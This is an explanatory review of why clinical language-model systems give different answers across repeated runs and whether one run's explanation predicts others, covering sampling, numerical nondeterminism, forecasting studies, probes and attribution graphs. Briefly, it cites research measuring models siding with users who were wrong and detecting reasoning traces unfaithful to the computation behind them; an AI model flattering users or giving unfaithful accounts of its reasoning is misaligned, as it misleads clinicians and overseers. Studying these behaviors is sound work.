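# Does the explanation of one model run predict what other runs will output? The evidence from clinical AI

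## What changes between runs, and what an explanation is asked to predict

A clinical AI system takes in a patient's data and returns a prediction, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Many also return an explanation, such as a ranking of the laboratory values that counted most or a paragraph of reasoning. A system built on a language model can give different answers when it is run twice on the same patient's data, so it is risky to treat its explanation of one answer as a guide to how it behaves in general.

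Suppose a 66-year-old woman has diabetes, protein in her urine, and an estimated kidney filtration rate of 12, compared with 90 or more in a healthy adult. She is not on dialysis and does not take a renin–angiotensin inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug that also slows kidney disease. A hospital's language model reviews her medication and recommends starting one because she is losing protein, her potassium is still tolerable, and nothing in her record rules the drug out. An hour later, a colleague submits the identical record, and the model advises against the drug because, with kidneys this weak, it could raise her potassium to a dangerous level or injure her kidneys further.

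Both rationales are plausible. The 2024 guideline from KDIGO, the international body for kidney-disease guidelines, recommends starting these drugs at filtration rates of 15 and above, and makes no graded recommendation for or against starting them below that. Both arguments also occur in practice. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 100 synthetic kidney patients, 11 of them much like this one. GPT-5.4 recommended the drug for all 11, DeepSeek R1 for two and Gemini 3.1 Pro for one. When DeepSeek and Gemini did not recommend it, they mostly cited potassium or kidney injury. These differences are between models, which is why the patient above had to be invented, though repeated answers from a single model did not always match either.

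Suppose a doctor saw only the first run, where a run is one complete execution of the system on one input, ending in an output. Could she have told from its rationale that another run might give the opposite advice? *Trajectory-Level Stability of Agentic Clinical Reasoning in Sepsis*, a preprint posted without peer review in May 2026, notes in passing, while reviewing earlier work, that someone who can interpret one run still does not know whether the next will agree with it. This remark is part of the preprint's motivation and not a finding, because the study does not test any explanation method. It does measure how far repeated runs diverge, and five runs on one patient almost never agreed on treatment. Its patients come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified intensive-care records from a single Boston hospital that several other studies of clinical AI also use.

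### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is.

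*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.869. Raising it to 2 reduces the top token's probability to 0.453 and increases the last token's to 0.079, about four times its value at a temperature of 1. The scores stay the same throughout, and temperature changes only how much of the probability goes to the lower-scoring tokens.

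The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Each token has a slice of that interval as wide as its probability, and the software selects the token whose slice contains the number. Anyone who controls the random-number generator and everything else about the computation can repeat the draw, but users of a hosted model seldom control all of that.

The chosen token joins the text, and the network scores the next token based on everything written so far, so one draw can change the rest of the output. Suppose that at some point in the kidney patient's case "start" has a probability of 0.6 and "withhold" 0.4. Two runs in five will then pick "withhold". The rationale that follows will normally support withholding, and it can read just as fluently as a rationale for starting. An agent is a system in which the model also calls tools, such as a search of the patient's notes. Hydari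 and Iqbal point out that in an agent, a small difference in tokens can become a different search. The model then reads different evidence in the two runs.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice of tokens. Because a temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, software treats it as a special case and always takes the token with the highest score, a procedure known as greedy decoding. Identical input should then give identical text, but hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, often still give different text.

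Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, gives an example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fast routines on its chips add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the kidney patient's record can get very slightly different scores at noon and at midnight.

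The variation comes from the changing batch. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing their work in a random order. He argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. When he repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

*LLM-42* (2026) describes how such tiny discrepancies pass through the layers of the network and from token to token until they change the output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this happens when the two best scores are close; when one score is clearly higher, a change in the last digit makes no difference. In He's own test, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's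 birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After He replaced the routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

Numerical noise also matters when the temperature is above 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, across several chips, models and batch sizes, noise hardly changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 and had its largest effects on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token was already uncertain. Two almost equally likely words may mean the same thing, as with the two wordings of Feynman's birthplace, but if they lead to different treatments, temperature 0 gives the patient little protection against a recommendation that changes between runs.

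In a September 2025 copy of its documentation, Anthropic warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. Because of this variation, Yeh and colleagues queried every case three times at that setting. Some newer models do not let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, lists temperature as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7. A user on OpenAI's developer forum writes in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, except GPT-5.2 when its reasoning is off. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, includes an error message that limits temperature to its default value of 1. A reseller's page and forum posts are weak sources, and these settings change often, but a hospital should not assume that it can reduce the randomness.

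A hospital that runs its own model on its own machines could use routines like He's to get the same text every time. But getting the same text would not tell the hospital whether the model had scored it far above the alternatives or ahead only in the last digit.

### Repeating the explanation, the query or the training

Researchers use words like "consistency" and "stability" for experiments that have little in common. Three of these experiments repeat something, and two others deliberately change something. Their results are often reported together as if they measured the same thing.

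| Comparison | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a prediction again | Trained model, patient, prediction | Chance within the explanation method |
| Query the model again | Trained model, patient, prompt, settings | Sampled tokens, numerical noise |
| Retrain the model | Training data, model design, patient | Chance in training, such as the starting weights |
| Change the input | Trained model, settings | The patient's data or the wording of the prompt |
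| Use a different model | Patient, prompt | The model |

Which kind of repetition matters depends on the system. A conventional risk score, computed by a fixed classifier, is the same every time it is computed from the same laboratory values. Its explanation may still vary, because some explanation methods test the classifier on randomly altered copies of the patient's data. Training again on the same data may also produce a classifier that reaches similar scores by relying on different laboratory values. For a language model, repeating the query is the experiment that bears directly on the kidney patient. However, a provider can change the model or the way requests are routed without announcing it, in which case the repeated query compares two different systems.

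Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, take two terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement under identical conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the experimenter has stated in advance. To measure repeatability, they ran each case 100 times with the same prompt. To measure reproducibility, they compared five prompts that each asked for a different style of diagnostic reasoning, which the table classes as a change of input. Other researchers, including Yeh and colleagues, use "reproducibility" for plain repeated queries, so readers can't tell from the word alone which experiment was run.

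The comparisons can also be hard to separate within one study. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked seven chatbots 78 questions about childhood obesity, three times each. Some questions came in pairs. One asked which of two healthy ten-year-olds, alike except in one characteristic such as household income, had the higher risk of obesity; the other gave both children the same extra risk factor. If a chatbot's answer differs between the two questions, the added fact may have changed it, or it may have changed by chance, as it can between two runs of a single question. Wang and colleagues took the majority answer of the three runs, which helps, but three runs provide little evidence for distinguishing chance from a real effect. They also used the chatbots' public web pages, to see what a parent would see, so they could not set or record the temperature.

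### Explanations, and what a reader might want from them

This literature uses four kinds of explanation. A feature attribution scores each input's share in the prediction, such as how much potassium and age each counted towards "withhold". A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning pathway is an ordered chain of clinical steps, from findings through disease mechanism to diagnosis, that a separate method constructs to explain one prediction. An attribution graph maps which of the network's internal features contributed to one output token on one prompt. All four usually describe a single prediction.

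Researchers judge such explanations by at least three standards. Explanation stability is how little the explanation changes when someone repeats the explanation, the run or the training. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the output. Simulatability is how well a person with the explanation can predict the system's outputs on other inputs. An explanation can do well on one standard and poorly on another, as some invented cases show.

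An explanation can be stable across runs and still be unfaithful. For example, a sepsis alarm's explanation might always cite high lactate and low blood pressure when the model's output actually depends on whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. A nurse who relied on that explanation would wrongly expect an alarm for every patient with those signs but no culture order.

An explanation can be faithful to its own run without being stable across runs or useful for prediction. In the kidney patient's case, an attribution graph might correctly record the thousands of internal features behind the word "withhold". If the model wrote different sentences before reaching its advice on the next run, an equally correct graph would look quite different. And no doctor could use a graph that large to predict the advice for the next patient.

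The remaining case is a model that predicts hospital readmission only from the number of drugs a patient takes. The explanation it generates is frailty on one run and many chronic illnesses on another. Both explanations are false, because the model used only the drug count. But frail people and people with many chronic illnesses tend to take many drugs, so a doctor who believed either explanation would predict most of the model's outputs correctly.

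The doctor with the kidney patient wants something related to simulatability, but simulatability tests usually cover other patients, and she wants to predict other runs on this one. Explanation stability does not let her do that either, because the explanation can change while the answer stays the same, and the reverse. Two runs might both advise against the drug, one because of potassium and the other because of kidney injury. Or both might cite the patient's potassium of 5.2, one as tolerable and the other as a warning, and give opposite advice. To predict the second run's answer, she would need some indication of how close the first run came to giving a different one, and a rationale for one answer may not include that.

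## What one run can reveal about the others in principle

How close a run came to a different answer is a matter of probabilities, and a single run does not display them. For a given record, model and settings, every rationale the model might write has some probability, and so does every answer that might follow it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) gives the formal version for models that reason before they answer. If x is the patient's record, E the reasoning, made up of steps C₁ to C_K, and Y the answer, then

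$$P(E, Y \mid x) = P(Y \mid x, E)\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(C_k \mid x, C_1, \dots, C_{k-1})$$

Adding this up over all the reasoning that could lead to an answer gives the overall probability of that answer.

A second run starts again from the record. None of run 1's text goes into it, so run 2 is an independent draw from the same distribution:

$$P(Y_2 \mid x, E_1, Y_1) = P(Y_2 \mid x)$$

Someone who knew the distribution would therefore learn nothing about run 2 from run 1's explanation, however detailed or faithful. The same is true of a feature attribution or an attribution graph computed from run 1. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) start from the same fact in *Thought Branches*. They argue that one chain of thought is not enough to interpret a reasoning model, so they resample from chosen points in the trace.

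A doctor doesn't know the distribution, of course. Run 1's explanation can help her, but only by telling her something about it.

### A patient on whom the model is split

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering "sepsis" for one patient and a 30% chance of answering "no sepsis". Two independent runs will both answer "sepsis" 49% of the time and both answer "no sepsis" 9% of the time, so they will agree 58% of the time. An observer who knows the model's probabilities should guess "sepsis" every time, and she will be right 70% of the time. If she instead guesses that the second run will repeat the first, she will be right only 58% of the time, because the first run sometimes gives the less likely answer.

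An observer who knows nothing about the model might start by treating every probability of "sepsis" from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If s of n runs answer "sepsis", Bayes' rule then puts the probability that the next run will answer "sepsis" at (s + 1)/(n + 2). One "sepsis" run therefore raises her estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which happens to be close to the true 0.7. But there is a 30% chance that her first run will answer "no sepsis", which would lower her estimate to 1/3.

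Her estimate so far uses only the answer, but an explanation could add information. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are clear cases, for whom the model answers "sepsis" in 95% of runs, and half are borderline, for whom it does so in 55%. The doctor can't tell from the record which group a patient belongs to. If run 1 answers "sepsis", she should expect about an 80% chance that run 2 will too. Suppose also that 60% of the explanations for "sepsis" answers contain a hedge when the patient is borderline, such as a remark that the raised lactate may have another cause, but only 10% do when the case is clear. She should then lower her forecast to 64% if run 1's explanation contains a hedge and raise it to 87% if it doesn't.

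The hedge helps because it is more common in one group than in the other, whether or not it affected the answer. If the rationales read the same for clear and borderline patients, her forecast would stay at 80%, however faithful the rationales were.

### What repetition buys

The doctor could also run the model again. If each further run has a chance q of giving a different answer, then n further runs all give the same answer with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest q consistent with n identical answers at 95% confidence.

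| Identical answers | Chance of a different answer that they still allow |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. After five identical answers, the observer who began with no opinion would put the chance of a different sixth answer at one in seven. But the model split 0.7 to 0.3 will answer "sepsis" five times in a row about one time in six, and a hospital could easily conclude from those answers that the case is settled. The three runs per case that Yeh and colleagues used can reveal that an answer is unstable, but three matching runs are only weak evidence of stability.

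The same caution applies to a larger experiment outside medicine. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran four open models ten times on each prompt in six tests of behavior, such as whether a model refuses a request or sides with a user who was in the wrong. Between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and the test. The researchers call the model "behaviorally certain" on the rest, but ten identical outcomes are compatible with a 26% chance of the other outcome, so some of those prompts would probably produce both if run more times.

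Clear cases also need fewer runs than borderline ones, so using a fixed number is wasteful. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, from a few independent samples and allows drawing more until the estimate is good enough.

Agreement between runs can provide information that one run's token probabilities lack. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) tested how well each predicts a wrong answer on 198 difficult science questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, uncertainty measured within a single run scored about 0.42, and the agreement rate scored about 0.78. Adding the single-run measure to the agreement rate raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045 across three models, but for each model the gain could have been due to chance. These scores are for predicting errors, which is different from predicting what other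 runs will output, because a model can repeat a wrong answer every time.

### When runs are not independent

All of this assumes that run 2 uses the same model and starts from the record alone. If both runs continue from the same partial reasoning, any effect of that reasoning on the output probabilities is common to both. In one of Kortukov and colleagues' examples, the model had a 70% chance of complying with a request after a first sentence beginning "Okay, so I need to", but a 40% chance after one beginning "Alright, so I need to".

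Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured the effect of shared reasoning on probability estimates in three domains. One was deciding whether to test a person for chronic kidney disease, using patient data from a US health survey. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had a model reason about the case several times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. In both models they tried, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a single case.

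They then used the model's responses after one piece of reasoning to predict its responses after another. This still worked to some extent, though generally less well than when both sets of responses followed the same reasoning. We would expect this from the probability argument, since separate runs on one patient share a distribution, and an observer who doesn't know that distribution can learn about it from any of them. But the predictions used the other branch's probabilities and decisions, and nobody tested whether the wording of its reasoning would have helped.

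Memory can also link runs. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) models an agent whose every action depends on a stored log of earlier events. The model covers a single run, but if a product loads such a log into the next session, the second run will depend on the first in the same way. A hospital creates the same link deliberately when it gives one run's rationale to a second run for review. If the second run agrees, it may have followed the first, which would make the agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two separate runs.

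Even a hundred identical answers from a model guarantee nothing about what an updated version will output.

### How to test an explanation directly

An experiment could test whether real explanations help in the way the hedge did. The model would run at least twice on each of many patients, with nothing shared between runs. One forecaster would see the patient's record and run 1's answer, and give a probability for run 2's answer. A second forecaster would also see run 1's explanation. Both would learn from one set of patients and make their forecasts on a different set. If the explanation contains any further information about other runs, the second forecaster will score better.

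The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 for "sepsis" and 0 for "no sepsis". The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Neither score can average zero when the model's output varies between runs. For the patient with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, someone who knew them exactly would still average a Brier score of 0.21.

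The improvement may be small even when the explanation is useful. In the invented hospital, among patients whose first run answered "sepsis", the doctor would average 0.158 without the explanation and 0.147 with it. She would average 0.121 if she knew which patients were borderline, so the hedge provides a little under a third of that possible improvement. Single outcomes are noisy, so the study would need about 300 such patients for the expected improvement to be twice its standard error. A study with a few dozen patients would probably miss it, though more runs per patient would help.

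The comparison can also mislead if the forecaster makes poor use of the record without the explanation. An explanation that merely restates the important findings will then improve her forecasts and seem to reveal something about the run. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows a similar problem in predicting whether a model's answer will be correct. The model's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute) early in its reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, though they could still distinguish between two answers to the same question.

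Smolin and Wilder put 16 differently worded questions about each case to a range of models and predicted each response from the others. For the best models, a single request for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. If a doctor can get most of what she needs by asking for a number, tests should also require a page-long rationale to predict other responses better than that number does.

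### The nearest thing to the direct test

A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that used Brier or log scores to compare forecasts of a second run's output made with and without the first run's explanation. The search used no clinical terms and did not cover PubMed, so such a clinical study may exist.

The closest study is *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026). They ran a small open reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each of 4,500 problems in fact-checking, logic and arithmetic. They then trained a copy of the model to read one run and forecast how often its answer would recur in the others. When the copy was given the question, reasoning and answer, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.568 with the actual rates, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. When they trained it without the reasoning,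 the correlation fell to 0.316. The question alone gave 0.348, so the forecasts improved a good deal with the reasoning but not with the answer by itself.

This is good evidence that a reasoning trace can carry information about other runs, but weaker evidence that a person could extract it. On a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, the trained forecaster reached 0.740, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces as ordinary text, reached 0.224 and 0.267. Training may explain part of that gap, because the forecaster had seen thousands of examples of how often the model repeats itself and the other two had seen none. A doctor who has worked with a system for a year would have seen more examples than those two but fewer than the forecaster.

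A forecaster trained on the fact-checking and arithmetic problems did poorly on the logic problems, where its correlation was 0.005 until further training on them raised it to 0.438. A hospital would probably have to run its own model many times on its own cases before it could use the method. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the forecasts. Forecasts of 50%, 51% and 52% for three patients whose true rates are 20%, 60% and 95% would have a perfect rank correlation, but they would be little use to a doctor deciding whether to trust the model's answer.

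### Reading the spread from inside the model

The distribution might also be detectable in the network's hidden states. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these states to predict whether a model's answers would spread over many meanings or few. The probes worked across several models and tasks, and even on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Apart from numerical noise, that state is the same in every run, so the prediction depends on the model and the question. An observer who doesn't know the distribution could therefore learn about it without any run's explanation.

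When a model reasons at length, its state before reasoning may not be enough to predict its final answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced a model to answer forecasting questions without reasoning first. The probabilities computed from a single pass through the network matched the sampled distribution of these forced answers almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.982. But the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on only 67% of questions, and on 56% in the most recent set.

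Kortukov and colleagues applied their probes at the end of each sentence of the reasoning. The probes predicted the more likely of two behaviors with 64% to 91% accuracy. Their probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on the free-form tests and by 20 to 30 on the multiple-choice ones. However, the probes predicted how the same partial trace would continue. A fresh run begins without that trace, so an estimate that is accurate for the continuations could still be wrong for the next run.

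Users of a hosted model usually can't probe its internals, but they can ask it to predict its own answers. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and asked it to state, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its choices over ten reasoned runs than the choices it made without reasoning were. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, set a harder task, which was to summarize in writing all the answers a model might give and how likely each one is. By their definition, an ideal summary carries as much information about the model's next answer as the sampled answers do. Even advanced reasoning models of the time did poorly when asked to write one directly. Models could produce faithful summaries by sampling many answers and summarizing them,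 but this requires running the model repeatedly.

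## Methods that show the path behind one clinical prediction, and how they were tested

A doctor who can't run a model many times may want a fuller explanation of the one run she has. Researchers have tried at least three methods: building a chain of clinical steps from medical knowledge, tracing the features inside the network that led it to output a word, and asking a language model to explain another model's prediction. They evaluated these explanations using physicians' ratings, experiments that suppressed features, and users' objections. Some of the results are encouraging, but none of the tests measured whether the explanation of one run holds for the next.

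### A clinical chain behind a heart-attack prediction

A feature attribution can show that a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, counted towards a prediction of heart attack. It doesn't show how the patient's diabetes or smoking led to the damage. Yunguo Yu's 2026 preprint, *A Reasoning Pathway Explanation Framework for Clinical AI*, tries to show this using a graph of 34 cardiology concepts and two standard medical vocabularies. When a model predicts a heart attack, the framework returns chains that run in time order from the patient's risk factors through the disease mechanism to the diagnosis, with evidence attached to the steps.

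In one example, a 72-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure has nausea and upper abdominal pain, but no chest pain. The model predicts a heart attack with 78% confidence. The framework's chain starts at diabetes and continues through damage to the artery lining, fatty plaque, plaque rupture, a partial clot, and reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, ending with raised troponin.

The cardiology in this chain is sensible, but it comes from the graph. Yu says that the framework explains predictions after they are made, that its pathways may not reflect what the model computed, and that their faithfulness has yet to be tested. The chain could begin with diabetes even if the model had relied on troponin alone.

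The framework also estimates what would happen if the patient were different. For a 58-year-old smoker, it estimates that giving up smoking would reduce the probability of a heart attack from 88% to 35%. It calculates the lower figure by subtracting an importance weight from the original probability, and Yu describes the result as illustrative. A doctor might mistake this figure for a forecast of what the model would output for the same man as a non-smoker, but finding that output would require removing smoking from the record and running the model again.

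Yu evaluated the framework on 100 heart-attack cases. Thirteen were independent cases from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston intensive-care database. The other 87 were variations on three example cases, with the age shifted by up to ten years, the sex or race sometimes changed, risk factors added or removed, and the troponin level scaled to between half and twice its original value. No clinicians formally checked whether the resulting patients were plausible.

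Six metrics scored the structure of the explanations. The most relevant here, pathway-prediction consistency, measures how well a pathway fits the prediction it explains, and it averaged 0.85 ± 0.01. Yu also tested adversarially whether the metrics could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Only pathway-prediction consistency could, with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Some explanations of the expanded cases scored a perfect 1.00 ± 0.00, which Yu treats as confirmation that the software builds what its designer intended.

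The ± 0.01 in a figure like 0.85 ± 0.01 describes differences between patients, most of whom were variations on the same three people. It would be just as small if the model's answers changed from run to run, so it is not evidence of stability. If a model answered "heart attack" in only 70% of runs on every patient, two runs on the same patient would disagree 42% of the time, yet the framework could attach a well-fitting chain with a score near 0.85 to each "heart attack" answer.

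Repeating the explanation might not reveal much either. If the software is deterministic, the same patient and prediction will always produce the same chain, even when the model is almost evenly split on that patient. A forecaster who had the patient's record, the model's answer and the graph could write out the chain herself, so it would not help her predict a second run. The confidence figure might help, but she could get that without the chain.

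### What the physicians rated

Three physicians scored the explanations of 11 cases from 1 to 5 on five aspects of clinical quality. One case was a control with reversed reasoning and misleading what-if estimates. The abstract reports an average of 3.92 for the genuine cases and 2.13 for the control. Yu's supplement gives the scores for each case, and the averages for each type of case are below.

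| Type of case | Cases rated | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 3 | 4.38 |
| Expanded from an exemplar | 4 | 4.20 |
| Independent | 3 | 3.09 |
| Flawed control | 1 | 2.13 |

Seven of the ten genuine cases were exemplars or variations on them, and their scores raised the average. The independent cases are the best guide to how the framework would perform on new patients, and their scores were closer to the control's than to the other genuine cases'. In their comments on the independent cases, the physicians mostly asked for more evidence.

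The abstract also reports strong agreement between the physicians, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83. This is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than between raters. Calculated from the supplement's case averages, it is about 0.85 for all 11 cases but only about 0.2 for the seven exemplar and expanded cases. The physicians agreed that the control was bad and the independent cases were thin, but they agreed much less about which of the remaining explanations were better, where most scores were between 4 and 5.

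All three physicians flagged the control as a safety concern, and none flagged a genuine case. This is a useful result for a pilot, although the physicians were not blinded and all saw the cases in the same order. But the physicians were not asked to predict an output, and a physician can spot reversed medical logic without knowing anything about the model. The ratings therefore measure the quality of the medical logic in the chains.

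In Yu's comparison with feature attribution, the attributions came from a substitute model. It was trained to tell heart attack from heart failure using only demographics and other illnesses, and it did so rather poorly, with an AUC of 0.621. The supplement also lists raised troponin among the top attributed features for the 72-year-old woman, although it describes the substitute model as having no laboratory values. The comparison can illustrate how a list differs in format from a chain, but it can't show which better explains the original model.

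Connecting the framework to a larger medical knowledge graph would also give a doctor more to read. It added about 67 pathways per case, some of them based on wrongly matched terms. The evaluation of the pathway framework did not include repeated runs, although Yu also wrote the sepsis preprint about them.

### Tracing one word through the network

Attribution graphs start from the network's own computation, so there is more reason to think they are faithful to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name one further symptom to ask her about, and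 it answered "visual disturbances".

A network's individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to perform many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's neurons using 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at once, and many represent something a person can name, such as pregnancy or a headache. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the result a replacement model.

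The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers add an error term wherever its numbers differ from Claude's on the prompt being studied. They also copy Claude's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. These changes make the replacement "local", meaning valid for one prompt. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a local replacement keeps the original layer outputs by adding the errors back. It therefore matches the original model on that prompt however much the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is complete.

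With everything else fixed, the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to another feature or to a candidate for the next token. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, write the contribution of a source feature s to a target t as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is how active the source feature is and w is its effective influence on the target on this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues then remove the features and links that contribute little, and group the remaining features by hand under labels.

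In the graph for the pregnant patient, features for her condition and symptoms feed into features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, although the word "preeclampsia" is not in the prompt. Pregnancy contributes most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then feed into features for other signs of the disease, including visual problems and protein in the urine, Claude's two most likely answers. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile-duct disease, are active at the same time.

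The researchers tested this account by suppressing the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. Features for the associated signs became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible chain, because changing a step inside the model changed the output as expected from the graph.

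It is still evidence about one prompt, and the intervention was strong. When Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method, they suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than switching them off. Such an experiment can show that the features can change the answer, but not how much the answer would change under the smaller differences that arise between runs.

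The example is also favorable. The researchers describe the symptoms as textbook, and say their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. A harder medical case involves a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude asked about chest pain, then explained in writing that the answer would change how urgently he needed to be assessed. The graph linked his ankles and breathing to heart failure, as expected, but his symptoms contributed only weakly to the features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. The researchers could not tell whether the danger of that condition had influenced the choice of question, so the graph neither confirms nor rules out Claude's written claim about urgency.

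### One graph for each token

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt. In the preeclampsia example, that token comes at the very start of Claude's answer, when the only text before it is the prompt. Every run on that prompt therefore has the same features and scores at that point, apart from numerical noise, and the graph applies to all of them.

The graph can also help interpret runs that give a different answer. If one run outputs "visual disturbances" and another outputs "proteinuria" (protein in the urine), both answers draw on the same preeclampsia features. A doctor who understood the graph could reasonably expect both runs to be based on the same suspected diagnosis.

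This no longer works once the runs have written different text. Suppose the model in the kidney patient's case writes 300 tokens of reasoning before it recommends withholding the drug. A graph for the word "withhold" might trace it mainly to an earlier sentence calling her potassium dangerous. To find out why the model wrote that sentence, the doctor would need a graph at an earlier token. Another run might never write that sentence.

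A graph can show how the features gave "start" a probability of 0.6 and "withhold" 0.4, but not why the software's random draw picked "withhold" on this run. If the graph traces only the chosen word, the doctor may think the features determined the advice, when they slightly favored "start".

Some graphs include the alternatives. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces back from the five highest-scoring candidates for a token and records how much each feature contributes to each candidate. Where the kidney patient's runs diverge, such a graph could show which features favor "start" and which favor "withhold". The probabilities of those two words would be enough to predict another run on her case, but the graph would be more useful for guessing how the model might treat a similar patient with lower potassium.

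Finding that point takes a lot of time. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person can often see the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually gets the overall picture in one to two hours. At ten minutes per token, a 300-token rationale would take 50 hours. Shen and colleagues reduce the work by tracing only selected tokens. They discard the tokens about which the model was most certain, then replace each remaining candidate with an alternative and let the model finish the sentence. They keep the tokens whose replacement most changes the sentence and what follows.

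We would also expect separate runs to diverge at uncertain tokens with large consequences, but Shen and colleagues use the selected tokens to detect whether a written reasoning trace matches the computation behind it. They compare a graph of the displayed sentences with one built from the model's internal circuits, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithfulness. Their method beat earlier detectors on four datasets. A trace that passed this test would be a better guide to its own run, but the model could still write a different trace on the next run.

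### Whether the same features turn up again

Graphs for single tokens are more useful if the same mechanisms recur across prompts, which they do in some simple cases. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues graphed the same question about Oakland and found that Claude activated features for California and then answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, Claude answered "Sacramento". One could have predicted this answer from the two graphs, although neither described the altered run.

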